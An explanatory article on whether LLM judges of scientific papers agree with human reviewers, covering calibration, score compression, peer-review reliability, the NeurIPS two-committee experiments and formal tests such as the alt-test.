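# Do LLM judges of scientific writing agree with human experts, and what do their scores mean?

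## What an LLM judge of scientific writing does, and the two claims about it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to score, rank or compare texts in place of a human evaluator. In science, these texts are conference papers, research ideas, grant proposals and, more recently, the long reports that AI research tools write. An LLM judge follows the same routine as traditional peer review, in which a few experts in the field read the work independently, write down what they think and usually give it a score.

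Researchers test LLM judges mainly by comparing their scores with those human experts gave the same texts, and two claims recur. The first is that an LLM can agree with human experts more than the experts agree with one another. The second is that its absolute scores are poorly calibrated, so a 7 from the judge does not mean the same thing as a 7 from an expert. Both can be true of the same judge, because the first claim usually concerns the order of the texts and the second concerns where the scores fall on the scale.

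### One judging call

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) prints the full prompts from an audit of twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so readers can follow a single call from start to end. The papers were submissions to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Guo first removes the authors' names and acknowledgements, cuts the paper off at the reference list and keeps at most 60,000 bytes, or about 10,000 words. Guo then prompts the model to act as an experienced ICLR reviewer and to score as a typical one would, without inflating or deflating scores, given that most submissions fail. Web searches are forbidden. The prompt then gives the rubric, which here is the conference's own review form. The form has three sub-scores from 1 to 3 (presentation, informativeness, soundness), each with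 a line on what the numbers mean, followed by open fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. It also asks for an overall rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance) and a confidence level. The paper's text follows the form.

The model writes its review and ends with a line that repeats its numerical scores in a fixed format, so that a program can read them. In response to a follow-up question, it estimates the paper's percentile among all submissions and its chance of acceptance. Studies of agreement mostly use the numbers rather than the prose.

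Other studies vary nearly every part of this setup, and many use a scale from 1 to 10. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) separates three choices: the procedure that turns a paper into a score, how much of the paper the model reads, and the model itself. Its simplest procedure, direct rating, calls the model once per paper with a description of each band of the 1–10 scale. The model saw only the title and abstract, or a summary of 200 to 300 words, so a paper's score can depend on very little of its text. Guo also cut text from the papers, but 67 of 68 ratings stayed the same when three of the models read the complete text.

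The score can also differ each time a model rates the same paper, because the model picks its words partly at random. Huang and Zhou ran direct rating three times on all 11,513 scored ICLR 2025 submissions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Only about 42% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between papers. Guo's newer models were steadier. Guo ran four of them twice, and for each, between one and five of the 22 to 24 papers crossed the line between rejection and acceptance on the second run.

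### Why researchers and conferences use them

Submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. ICLR (2026) reported in its fact sheet that submissions rose 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, while the number of reviewers rose 18%. In a retrospective on the same round, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews. Part of the trouble is that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, as ICLR reported when it set out its policies for 2027. For that year ICLR limited the number of papers per author, saying that growth "has begun to strain the review system".

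Some conferences officially use LLMs in peer review. AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting an AI-generated review alongside the human ones, as Guo notes. According to AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027, authors would receive an AI review together with the human reviews on 16 November 2026. Reviewers also use LLMs unofficially. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. In the survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under a complete ban on LLMs said they had used one anyway. The reviewers' scores may therefore not be a purely human standard for checking an LLM judge.

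Experts are expensive as well as scarce. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 79 researchers to review short research proposals, some written by people and some by an LLM. They paid $25 a review, and each review took 32 minutes on average. Their system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, and about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates. One expert review of each remaining idea would have cost about $35,000 and taken about 750 hours, so they had an LLM sort them.

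Human reviewers are hardest to fit into that last use, as an automatic signal of quality inside an AI research system. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, runs the experiments and writes papers about the results. Its automated reviewer costs $0.25 to $0.50 a paper. The prompt for the next idea can include the scores of earlier papers, so an error in those scores can affect what the system works on next.

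### Where the two claims met

Both claims appear in the paper by Si and colleagues. To build their sorter, they tried LLMs on about 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions, whose review scores and decisions are public. They found the models "poorly calibrated" when prompted directly for the final score or decision. The models did better at pairwise comparison, picking the better of two papers, and the sorter uses that method.

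Si and colleagues wrote that most earlier work on research ideas had relied on LLM judges because others had observed that LLMs can agree with human evaluators more than humans agree among themselves. They cited *The AI Scientist*, whose LLM reviewer's scores tracked the average human score slightly more closely than two human reviewers' scores tracked each other. They did not adopt this reasoning themselves. In their own comparison on research ideas, LLM judges agreed with humans less than humans agreed with each other. They also warned that even a judge that matched human agreement might be "trading variance for bias", that is, scoring more consistently than people do while relying on superficial cues.

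These remarks from 2024 describe that year's models, chiefly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which their makers have since replaced several times. They are not general facts about LLMs. Still, something like both patterns appeared again in Guo's audit of November 2026. Three current models ranked papers closer to the average of two reviewers than a third reviewer did, although the margins of error for most of these differences just include zero. All twenty models gave nearly every paper one of the two middle scores on the four-point scale.

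### Five invented papers

A small numerical example shows how the claims fit together. Suppose two experts and an LLM judge score five papers from 1 to 10, and a conference accepts any paper with a score of 6 or more.

| Paper | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Mean of the experts | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

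The human reference is the score used to check the judge. Here it is the mean of the experts' scores, but a study can also use a single expert's score, and the choice changes the results.

Percentage agreement is the share of papers on which two raters reach the same verdict. The experts agree on A, B and E, which is 60%. The judge and the experts' mean agree on A, D and E, also 60%. Some of that is luck, since two people who hand out verdicts at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

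κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each expert accepts two papers in five, so chance agreement between them is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.17. The judge accepts four papers in five and the reference accepts two, so their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. Raw agreement is 60% in both cases, but the judge's kappa is higher because its acceptance rate makes chance agreement lower.

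Correlation (Pearson's r) measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. For the two experts it is 0.35. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) does the same with the papers' places in the order instead of their scores. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of papers. From worst to best, Expert 1 has the order A, C, B, E, D and Expert 2 has B, A, D, C, E. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. The judge's order matches that of the experts' mean exactly, so there ρ is 1. Against either expert alone it is 0.8. In this little example the first claim is simply true: the judge agrees with each expert far better than the experts agree with each other.

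Yet every one of the judge's scores is 2 points too high. Its mean absolute error against the reference, which is the average size of the gap regardless of direction, is 2.0. Its mean offset, which keeps the direction, is +2.0, and researchers call a positive offset score inflation. The experts differ from each other by exactly 2 points on every paper, so their mean absolute error is also 2.0. But their gaps go in both directions and nearly cancel, so their mean offset is only 0.4. Mean absolute error alone therefore cannot distinguish scatter between people from a constant shift in the judge.

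A judge's scores are calibrated if a reader can take them at face value, so that texts the judge gives a 6 average about 6 with experts. Here the paper the judge gives a 6 averages 4 with experts, so the second claim is also true. As a result, the judge accepts B and C, which the experts on average would reject. In this case, subtracting 2 from each of the judge's scores, or raising its accept line from 6 to 8, makes all five verdicts match the reference and raises kappa to 1. This recalibration doesn't change the order of the papers, so the rank correlation stays the same.

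Conversely, a judge can be calibrated but unable to rank papers. A judge that gives every paper a 5 has an offset of zero and counts as calibrated, because the experts' scores for those papers average 5. Its mean absolute error is 1.2, lower than that of the judge with the perfect order. By rejecting every paper, it reaches 60% agreement on verdicts, though its kappa is 0. It cannot identify the best paper, and its rank correlation is undefined because all its scores are the same.

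Real judges show the pattern in the table less clearly. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 ICLR 2025 submissions from their abstracts. Its direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the mean human score, the highest of the five procedures they compared, though almost level with the second. Its scores averaged 2.13 points above the human ones, and with the accept line at 6, kappa was 0.03, barely above chance. Unlike the invented judge, it also mostly used a narrow part of the scale, which is called compression. It put 97% of its scores between 6 and 8, while the human averages ran from 1 to 10. Subtracting a constant does not undo compression. Compression also affects the ranking because it produces many ties. Here, 87 of the 232 papers shared the top score, so the scores could not identify the judge's best 20.

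For the same reason, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, report offset, absolute error and rank correlation separately for each of ten prompts tested on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. They point out that similar rankings can coexist with a systematic offset. With DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, adding the selective standards of an area chair (the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision) to the prompt reduced the mean offset by more than a point but hardly changed the rank correlation.

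## How far experts agree with one another

In the five-paper example, the human reference was the mean of two experts who differed by 2 points on every paper. Real reviewers also differ, so it makes sense to treat the human reference as a measurement with its own error. The size of that error limits how closely any judge can match the reference.

### A score as a measurement

The simplest model splits each score into two parts:

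score = consensus value of the text + deviation of the reviewer

The consensus value is the average score the text would get from everyone who might have reviewed it. The deviation is whatever separates one reviewer from that average: a harsh temperament, a missed error, a different taste. Reliability, written R here, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts:

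R = variance of consensus values / (variance of consensus values + variance of deviations)

If R is 1, all reviewers of a text give it the same score, and if R is 0, the score depends only on who reviewed it. R is also the expected correlation between two independent reviewers' scores, because those scores share only the consensus value.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a slightly more detailed version of the model to about 6,000 scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which they had chaired. They split the deviation into a constant offset for each reviewer, since some people score everything low, and an opinion about the particular paper. The consensus values had a variance of 1.28, the offsets 0.24 and the opinions 1.27. Chairs can estimate the offsets and subtract them because most reviewers score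 several papers. R is then 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, so half the remaining variation in scores is opinion that the other reviewers do not share.

### What averaging does

Averaging several reviewers leaves the consensus value alone and shrinks the deviations, since one reviewer's generosity tends to offset another's severity. With k independent reviewers, the variance of the deviations falls to 1/k of its size. The reliability of the mean is then

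R(k) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula.

For ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou estimated a reliability of 0.327 for one reviewer, using the 8,655 submissions that authors did not withdraw. Each paper had 4.05 reviewers on average, so the reliability of the mean is (4.05 × 0.327) / (1 + 3.05 × 0.327), or 0.663. Four reviewers are twice as reliable as one, but a third of the variation in the reference still comes from who happened to review the paper. Further reviewers help less and less:

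| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling on a judge's correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The ceiling on a judge's correlation with the mean reviewer score is the square root of that mean's reliability. Even a judge that gave every paper exactly its consensus value could not predict how the mean deviates from that value, because the deviation depends on which reviewers the paper drew. The judge's correlation with the mean would be the standard deviation of the consensus values divided by the standard deviation of the mean scores, and the square of that ratio is the reliability of the mean. Huang and Zhou put the ceiling for ICLR 2025 at 0.815, so a judge that reached 0.8 there would be nearly perfect by this standard.

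The ceiling holds only for a judge with no information about the particular reviewers. A judge that had read their reviews could exceed it, and any judge might exceed it by luck in a small sample. Strictly, the ceiling is for Pearson's r, though Huang and Zhou also compare rank correlations with it.

A human reviewer's scores correlate much less with the mean of the other reviewers' scores, because the reviewer's own deviation also lowers the correlation. For one ICLR 2025 reviewer compared with the mean of about three others, the model predicts a correlation of about 0.44. Huang and Zhou measured a rank correlation of 0.445.

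Reliability also depends on which texts are in the sample. Huang and Zhou's smaller set of 232 papers, which they chose to cover most of the scale evenly, has a ceiling of 0.951. Very good and very bad papers are easier to tell apart, so adding more of them raises R even if the reviewers are no more careful. Part of the increase is an artefact of choosing papers by their mean score, since a paper can average 10 only if all its reviewers agree. So a judge's correlation of 0.4 means something different on each set.

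### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured agreement directly by having two committees review the same papers. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence picked about 10% of submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had both groups review each chosen paper separately. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger repeat in 2021. They assigned each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then randomly split them between two copies of the paper without telling them that a second copy existed. The submitting authors responded to each set of reviews separately.

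| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the papers that each committee accepted. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. In 2021 they disagreed on 23.0% of papers, while committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. The 50.6% figure quoted for both years is, for 2014, the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted. That share is uncertain because it is based on few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence put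 it between 38% and a little over 60%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

The 2021 experiment's total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Counting these as agreement lowers the disagreement rate, and without them the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. However, some authors put more effort into answering the more favourable set of reviews, which probably made the committees disagree more often.

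The committees were independent of each other, so the correlation between their mean scores directly estimates the reliability of one committee's mean. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied in reverse, then gives the reliability of a single reviewer. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026; a different Huang from the co-author of Huang and Zhou) puts this at 0.26 for 2021 if each committee had four reviewers and 0.32 if it had three. The same calculation for 2014, with three reviewers, gives 0.29.

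That is well below the 0.50 that Cortes and Lawrence obtained from their model. They treat 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees' scores, but 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. If single reviewers correlate at 0.50, the mean scores of two committees of three should correlate at about 0.75.

Discussion is one likely reason for the gap. Reviewers on a committee read each other's reviews before they settle their scores, and their scores move closer together. Huang points out that in a model fitted to the final scores, this convergence counts as consensus about the paper. In 2021 the correlation between separate committees rose only from 0.575 for the first scores to 0.586 for the final ones. It should have risen more if discussion mostly brought reviewers closer to a value that other experts share.

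ICLR's public scores are also final scores, so 0.327 may overstate how much its reviewers agree. Kargaran and colleagues, whom Huang cites, compared ICLR scores before and after the authors' replies and found that disagreement between reviewers fell by roughly 9–10%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated, so part of the human reference in newer rounds may not be human.

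Estimates of reliability differ even for the same year. For a single reviewer at ICLR 2025, Huang estimates reliability at 0.427, while Huang and Zhou estimate it at 0.327. Huang includes withdrawn papers, which score lower and widen the spread of scores. Without those papers' scores, Huang's estimate falls to 0.371. Huang's model also estimates a continuous opinion behind each score, whereas Huang and Zhou use the scores as given. By Huang's method, reliability stayed between 0.376 and 0.481 from 2018 to 2025, as the number of papers grew from 969 to 11,513.

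### Fields and panels

Reliability varies by field within one conference. Qin and colleagues calculated the reliability of the mean score from three to five reviewers in the twelve largest areas of ICLR 2024. It was 0.725 for generative models and 0.720 for reinforcement learning, but 0.614 for datasets and benchmarks and 0.601 for societal questions such as AI ethics. Assuming four reviewers per paper, the highest and lowest figures correspond to reliabilities of about 0.40 and 0.27 for a single reviewer. They also limit a judge's correlation with the mean score to 0.85 and 0.78. A judge could therefore correlate less well with humans on ethics papers partly because the human scores are noisier. Papers in some fields may also be closer in quality, which lowers reliability even if reviewers disagree no more than in other fields.

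Reliability does not measure scoring habits that all the reviewers in a field share. If they all score a point low, averaging does not remove the deviation, and the model counts it as part of the paper's consensus value. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found signs of something like this shared habit in 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. Papers with the same mean score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. For 2026 papers averaging about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics. Area chairs may have been correcting for strict or generous fields, or using information that the scores leave out, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

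In one study of grant review, members of funding panels agreed with each other more than individual reviewers did. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, obtained the scores for four 2023 funding calls from UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the UK government's research funding. The scores of academics who reviewed individual proposals on request had an average correlation of 0.242 with each other. The average was 0.381 for panel members, who each assess several proposals.

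Panel members may use the scale more consistently because they see more proposals. But they could also see the reviewers' scores and comments when they scored, so part of their agreement comes from shared information. On the other hand, they scored only shortlisted proposals, and a narrower range of quality usually lowers a correlation. The correlation of 0.381 is therefore an imperfect measure of how far independent panel members agree.

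### Why experts disagree

The model combines all differences between reviewers into one deviation term, but those differences have several causes. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of the 203 split papers the other committee's reviews, asked what had happened, and received answers on 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement; perhaps one committee had felt a little more generous. Averaging is the right way to handle this ordinary kind of noise.

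Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Reviewers with different expertise notice different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. A second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points that the first raised. Averaging scores handles such cases badly. If one of four reviewers shows that a proof fails, the mean falls by only a quarter of what that reviewer took off. Discussion can help, because the other three may lower their scores once they read the objection. An LLM judge that spots the same error will look too harsh when compared with the plain mean.

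Other chairs described disagreements over how much a contribution was worth. After reading both sets of reviews, 45% still stood by their own committee's decision and only 7% thought the other committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers give different weights to clarity, rigour, originality and significance when they combine them into one score. Thelwall and colleagues add that in fields with competing schools of thought, a proposal's score may depend on whether the reviewer belongs to the same school. Even co-authors, who know the work well, disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time when ranking their joint papers in a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors.

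Adding reviewers does not resolve a disagreement about what makes a paper good. For example, half a field might value a paper's new theory and give it an 8, while the other half wants experiments and gives it a 4. The mean of many reviews would then be very close to 6, a score that none of the reviewers would give. If three quarters of the reviewers valued the theory, the mean would be close to 7. The consensus value therefore depends on the mix of reviewers as well as on the paper.

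A stable average can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. They would agree perfectly and still choose badly. A judge's distance from the mean can also mislead. If the judge gives the divided field's paper an 8, it is 2 points from the mean but agrees exactly with half the experts.

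## Why judge–human agreement can exceed human–human agreement

Two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2025 paper correlate at only about 0.33, but the mean score of several reviewers is easier to predict because averaging shrinks their individual deviations. Studies that find higher judge–human than human–human agreement often compare the judge with this mean, but compare the reviewers only with one another. The judge can therefore show higher agreement even if it is worse than a typical reviewer.

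### Four correlations

The model from the previous section shows how much easier the target is. Let v be the correlation between the judge's scores and the papers' consensus values. A single reviewer's scores correlate with the consensus values at √R, and the mean of k reviewers' scores correlates with them at √R(k). If the judge's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' deviations, which is plausible for a judge that has not read their reviews, the correlation between any two raters is the product of their correlations with the consensus values. The last column uses the ICLR 2025 reliability of 0.327 and a judge with v = 0.49.

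| Comparison | Formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | R | 0.33 |
| Judge and one reviewer | v√R | 0.28 |
| Judge and the mean of four reviewers | v√R(4) | 0.40 |
| One reviewer and the mean of three others | √R × √R(3) | 0.44 |

A study could truthfully report that this judge correlates at 0.40 with the human mean while two humans correlate with each other at only 0.33. But a single reviewer correlates at 0.44 with the mean of three colleagues, which matches what Huang and Zhou measured, and the judge would correlate at 0.38 with that same mean. The judge's correlation is lower than a human's whenever both are compared with the same reference, whether that is one reviewer or the mean of three.

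Against a single reviewer, the judge's correlation is v√R, which exceeds the human–human correlation R when v is above √R. This is a fair test because it compares how well the judge tracks the consensus (v) with how well one reviewer does (√R, which is 0.57 for ICLR 2025). Against the mean of k reviewers, the judge only needs v above R/√R(k) to beat the correlation between two reviewers. For ICLR 2025, that threshold is 0.40 with four reviewers and 0.35 with sixteen, and it approaches 0.33 as more are added. Adding reviewers to a study can therefore make the judge look better relative to people.

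*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a study outside science, reports an extreme case. Its LLM judge had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts, while pairs of experts averaged 0.158. The fairer comparison is with one expert's correlation with the mean of the other 15, which should be about 0.34 given a reliability of 0.158. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by a smaller margin. The sample was also probably small. On one of the rated dimensions, a correlation of 0.700 had a p-value of 0.024, which implies about ten observations.

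A judge can also fairly beat individual experts at agreeing with other experts. Each expert's scores depend on personal taste and on how attentive that expert was on the day, while a judge's scores may be closer to what experts as a group tend to think. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove a version of this for numerical scores in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. If the aim is to be close to the other raters, the best possible judge gives each text the raters' mean score and does at least as well as any individual on every text. When the experts' scores have low reliability, a judge can fall well short of that ideal and still do better than one expert.

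Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by comparing a reviewer with a mean that includes the reviewer's own score. For ICLR 2025, this would raise a reviewer's correlation from 0.44 with the mean of the three other reviewers to about 0.70 with the mean of all four. The mean doesn't include the judge's score, so this comparison favors the reviewer.

### The result from *The AI Scientist*

*The AI Scientist*, which Si and colleagues cited for the first claim, uses the mismatched comparison. Its reviewer is GPT-4o, which is given one example review, writes five reviews, revises through five rounds of self-reflection and then combines the results in the role of an area chair. On 500 ICLR 2022 papers, the correlation was 0.14 between two randomly chosen human reviewers and 0.18 between the LLM and the reviewers' average.

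These figures do not show that the LLM was better than a reviewer. If reliability was 0.14 and each paper had four reviewers, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the mean of the other three. The LLM's correlation of 0.18 is lower, and its expected correlation with a single reviewer would be only 0.11.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. With 500 papers, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so 0.14, 0.18 and 0.21 are hard to tell apart. The 0.14 is also surprisingly low, given that Huang's estimates for ICLR never fell below 0.376. Neither sampling error nor the inclusion of withdrawn papers seems enough to explain the difference. The 500 papers may have had an unusually narrow range of quality, which would have lowered the LLM's correlation too.

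*The AI Scientist* also compares decisions, but on different papers: the human figures come from the two committees at NeurIPS 2021 and the LLM's from ICLR 2022. It calls the LLM's F1 score of 0.57 superhuman, compared with 0.49 for the humans. F1 combines the share of good papers that a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it tends to rise when more of the papers are good. Each NeurIPS committee accepted about 23% of papers, while about 40% of the ICLR sample had been accepted. If the human error rates stayed the same on a sample like the ICLR one, the human F1 would be about 0.55, and most of the LLM's lead would disappear. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers and so does not depend on their proportions, was 65% for the LLM and 66% for the humans.

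The same project's later paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), again reports decisions comparable or superior to human consistency.

### Comparing with one reviewer at a time

Jiang and Ng make the fairer comparison in *Tech Overview* for their Stanford agentic reviewer, a free website that gives researchers feedback on drafts. The system searches for related work, reads or summarises the most relevant papers and writes a review. It also rates each paper on seven dimensions, such as originality, soundness and clarity. Jiang and Ng used 150 ICLR 2025 submissions to fit a linear regression that combines these ratings into one score, and tested it on 147 others. The score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

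Both figures use single reviewers as the reference, so averaging gives the system no advantage. Taken at face value, the figures show that the system tracks the consensus about as well as one reviewer does (v of 0.66, against 0.64 for a human). The human–human figure is believable, since it is close to Huang's reliability of 0.427 for the same year. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the system's relative performance, because discussion had already brought the human reviewers' scores closer together.

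But 147 papers is a small sample. The margin of error for a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.55. For the difference between the two correlations, it is roughly 0.15 either way, if each paper contributed one pair of reviewers. The system could therefore be clearly better or clearly worse than a single reviewer. The result also depends on the regression, which used human scores from the same conference and year to decide how much each dimension of the LLM's assessment counts. An LLM that simply gives an overall score is not fitted to human scores in this way.

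Jiang and Ng also tested how well the scores predict acceptance, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. One human score reached 0.84 and the system 0.75. They point out that these figures are not directly comparable, because the human's score helped decide whether the paper was accepted. Comparing a reviewer with a mean that includes the reviewer has the same problem. A fair test needs a decision that the reviewer had no part in, such as the other committee's decision in the NeurIPS experiments. Until someone runs that test, we can infer little from the 0.09 gap about which is the better judge.

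A study can avoid the problem by reporting the judge's agreement both with the pooled experts and with each expert alone. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this for three LLM judges that score entries in its benchmark. The judges' kappas against labels pooled from five experts were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, depending on the criterion. Their kappas against individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, similar to the range of 0.62 to 0.91 between experts. Pooling matters less when people agree this well. Switching the reference from one reviewer to the mean of four raises a reviewer's expected correlation from 0.80 to 0.87 when reliability is 0.8, compared with a rise from 0.33 to 0.46 when reliability is 0.327.

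Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) found in *Judge's Verdict* that, even on an easier task, an LLM judge can agree well with the experts' mean score but less well with individual experts. Three experts and 54 LLMs checked the same 1,994 answers to questions, comparing each with a correct answer. Thirty-six of the LLMs correlated at 0.80 or more with the experts' mean. When the researchers calculated each model's kappa with the experts one at a time, only 27 of the 36 came close to or exceeded the experts' kappa of 0.801 with one another. This is partly because kappa, unlike correlation, falls when a judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

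### A judge that gives every paper the average score

Some studies measure distance instead of correlation. They compare how far the judge's scores are from the human mean with how far one human's scores are from those of the other humans. This comparison can mislead even when both distances are measured from the same reference, because a judge's scores can be close to the human scores even if they don't depend on the papers at all.

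Take a judge that gives every paper the conference's average score. If one reviewer's scores have a variance of 1, the expected squared distances from the mean of k other reviewers are:

one reviewer: (1 − R) + (1 − R)/k

constant judge: R + (1 − R)/k

The second term is the error in the reference, which is the same for the reviewer and the constant judge. The reviewer adds a personal deviation with variance 1 − R, while the constant judge misses all the real differences between papers, which have variance R. So when the reliability R is below 0.5, the constant judge is closer to the other reviewers than a human is, regardless of how many other reviewers there are. For ICLR 2025, with three other reviewers, the typical distance (the square root of the expected squared distance) is 0.74 standard deviations for the constant judge and 0.95 for the human.

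Likewise, in the example of the five invented papers, the judge that always answers 5 differs from each expert by 1.4 points on average, while the experts differ from each other by 2 points.

LLM judges rarely give every paper the same score, but many keep their scores within a narrow range, which reduces their distance from human scores. Suppose a program moved each of one ICLR reviewer's scores about two-thirds of the way towards the conference average. The order of the papers would stay the same, but the typical distance from the other three reviewers would fall from 0.95 to 0.67. An LLM judge with a smaller error than a human may therefore have better judgement, or it may just give scores closer to the average. Reporting the error of a constant score alongside the LLM and human errors would help readers tell the difference.

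Calderon and colleagues compare judges by the share of texts on which the LLM is at least as close to the remaining raters as a human is. On a set of machine-written summaries, Mistral-7B, a small and weak model, did best on this measure, although its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. One of the four criteria was whether a summary is consistent with its source. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 out of 5 on this criterion, and Mistral also answered 5 most of the time, while the other models did so only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answers 5 would pass their test on such data, so they propose giving more weight to texts with rare scores.

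### Formal tests of replacement

The alt-test is a way to check whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people who rate the same texts, usually 50 to 100. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, text by text, whether the LLM's rating or that person's is closer to the others' ratings. The LLM beats that person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people. The margin allows for the lower cost of an LLM. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. In their simulations, an LLM exactly as noisy as the humans passed with a margin of 0.2 on fewer than 50 texts, but failed with margins below 0.1. Passing with a margin of 0.2 therefore does not show that an LLM is better than an expert.

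Leaving one person out makes the comparison like for like, but the test is hard to use on conference reviews because each paper has a different set of reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require the same people to score every text. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts, with three human scores for each, and calculates agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of raters. It then replaces one of the three scores with the LLM's and recalculates alpha. The LLM passes if, allowing for sampling error, the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

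For numerical scores, alpha between reviewers is roughly the reliability of one reviewer, so the model can predict how different judges would perform at ICLR 2025. The all-human panel has an alpha of 0.33, and the margin allows that to fall by about 0.07.

| LLM's scores | Alpha after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact consensus values | 0.42 | Pass |
| Consensus values plus one standard deviation | 0.22 | Fail |
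| The same average score for every paper | 0.16 | Fail |

The constant judge fails this test, so the test avoids the distance trap at this level of reliability. A judge that ranks perfectly also fails if its scores are too high. That is reasonable if its scores will be averaged directly with human scores, but a researcher who only needs a ranking should remove the offset first.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, none of which consists of reviews of scientific papers. The LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The task mattered most, with every model passing on restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about persuasion. One image dataset had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were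 at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin widens as people disagree more. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The reliability of 0.327 for ICLR 2025 is above the 0.2 threshold, but the 0.14 in *The AI Scientist* is below it. Baumann and colleagues also found a value below the threshold, 0.18, between pairs of reviewers across all of ICLR 2026, using scores from before the authors' replies.

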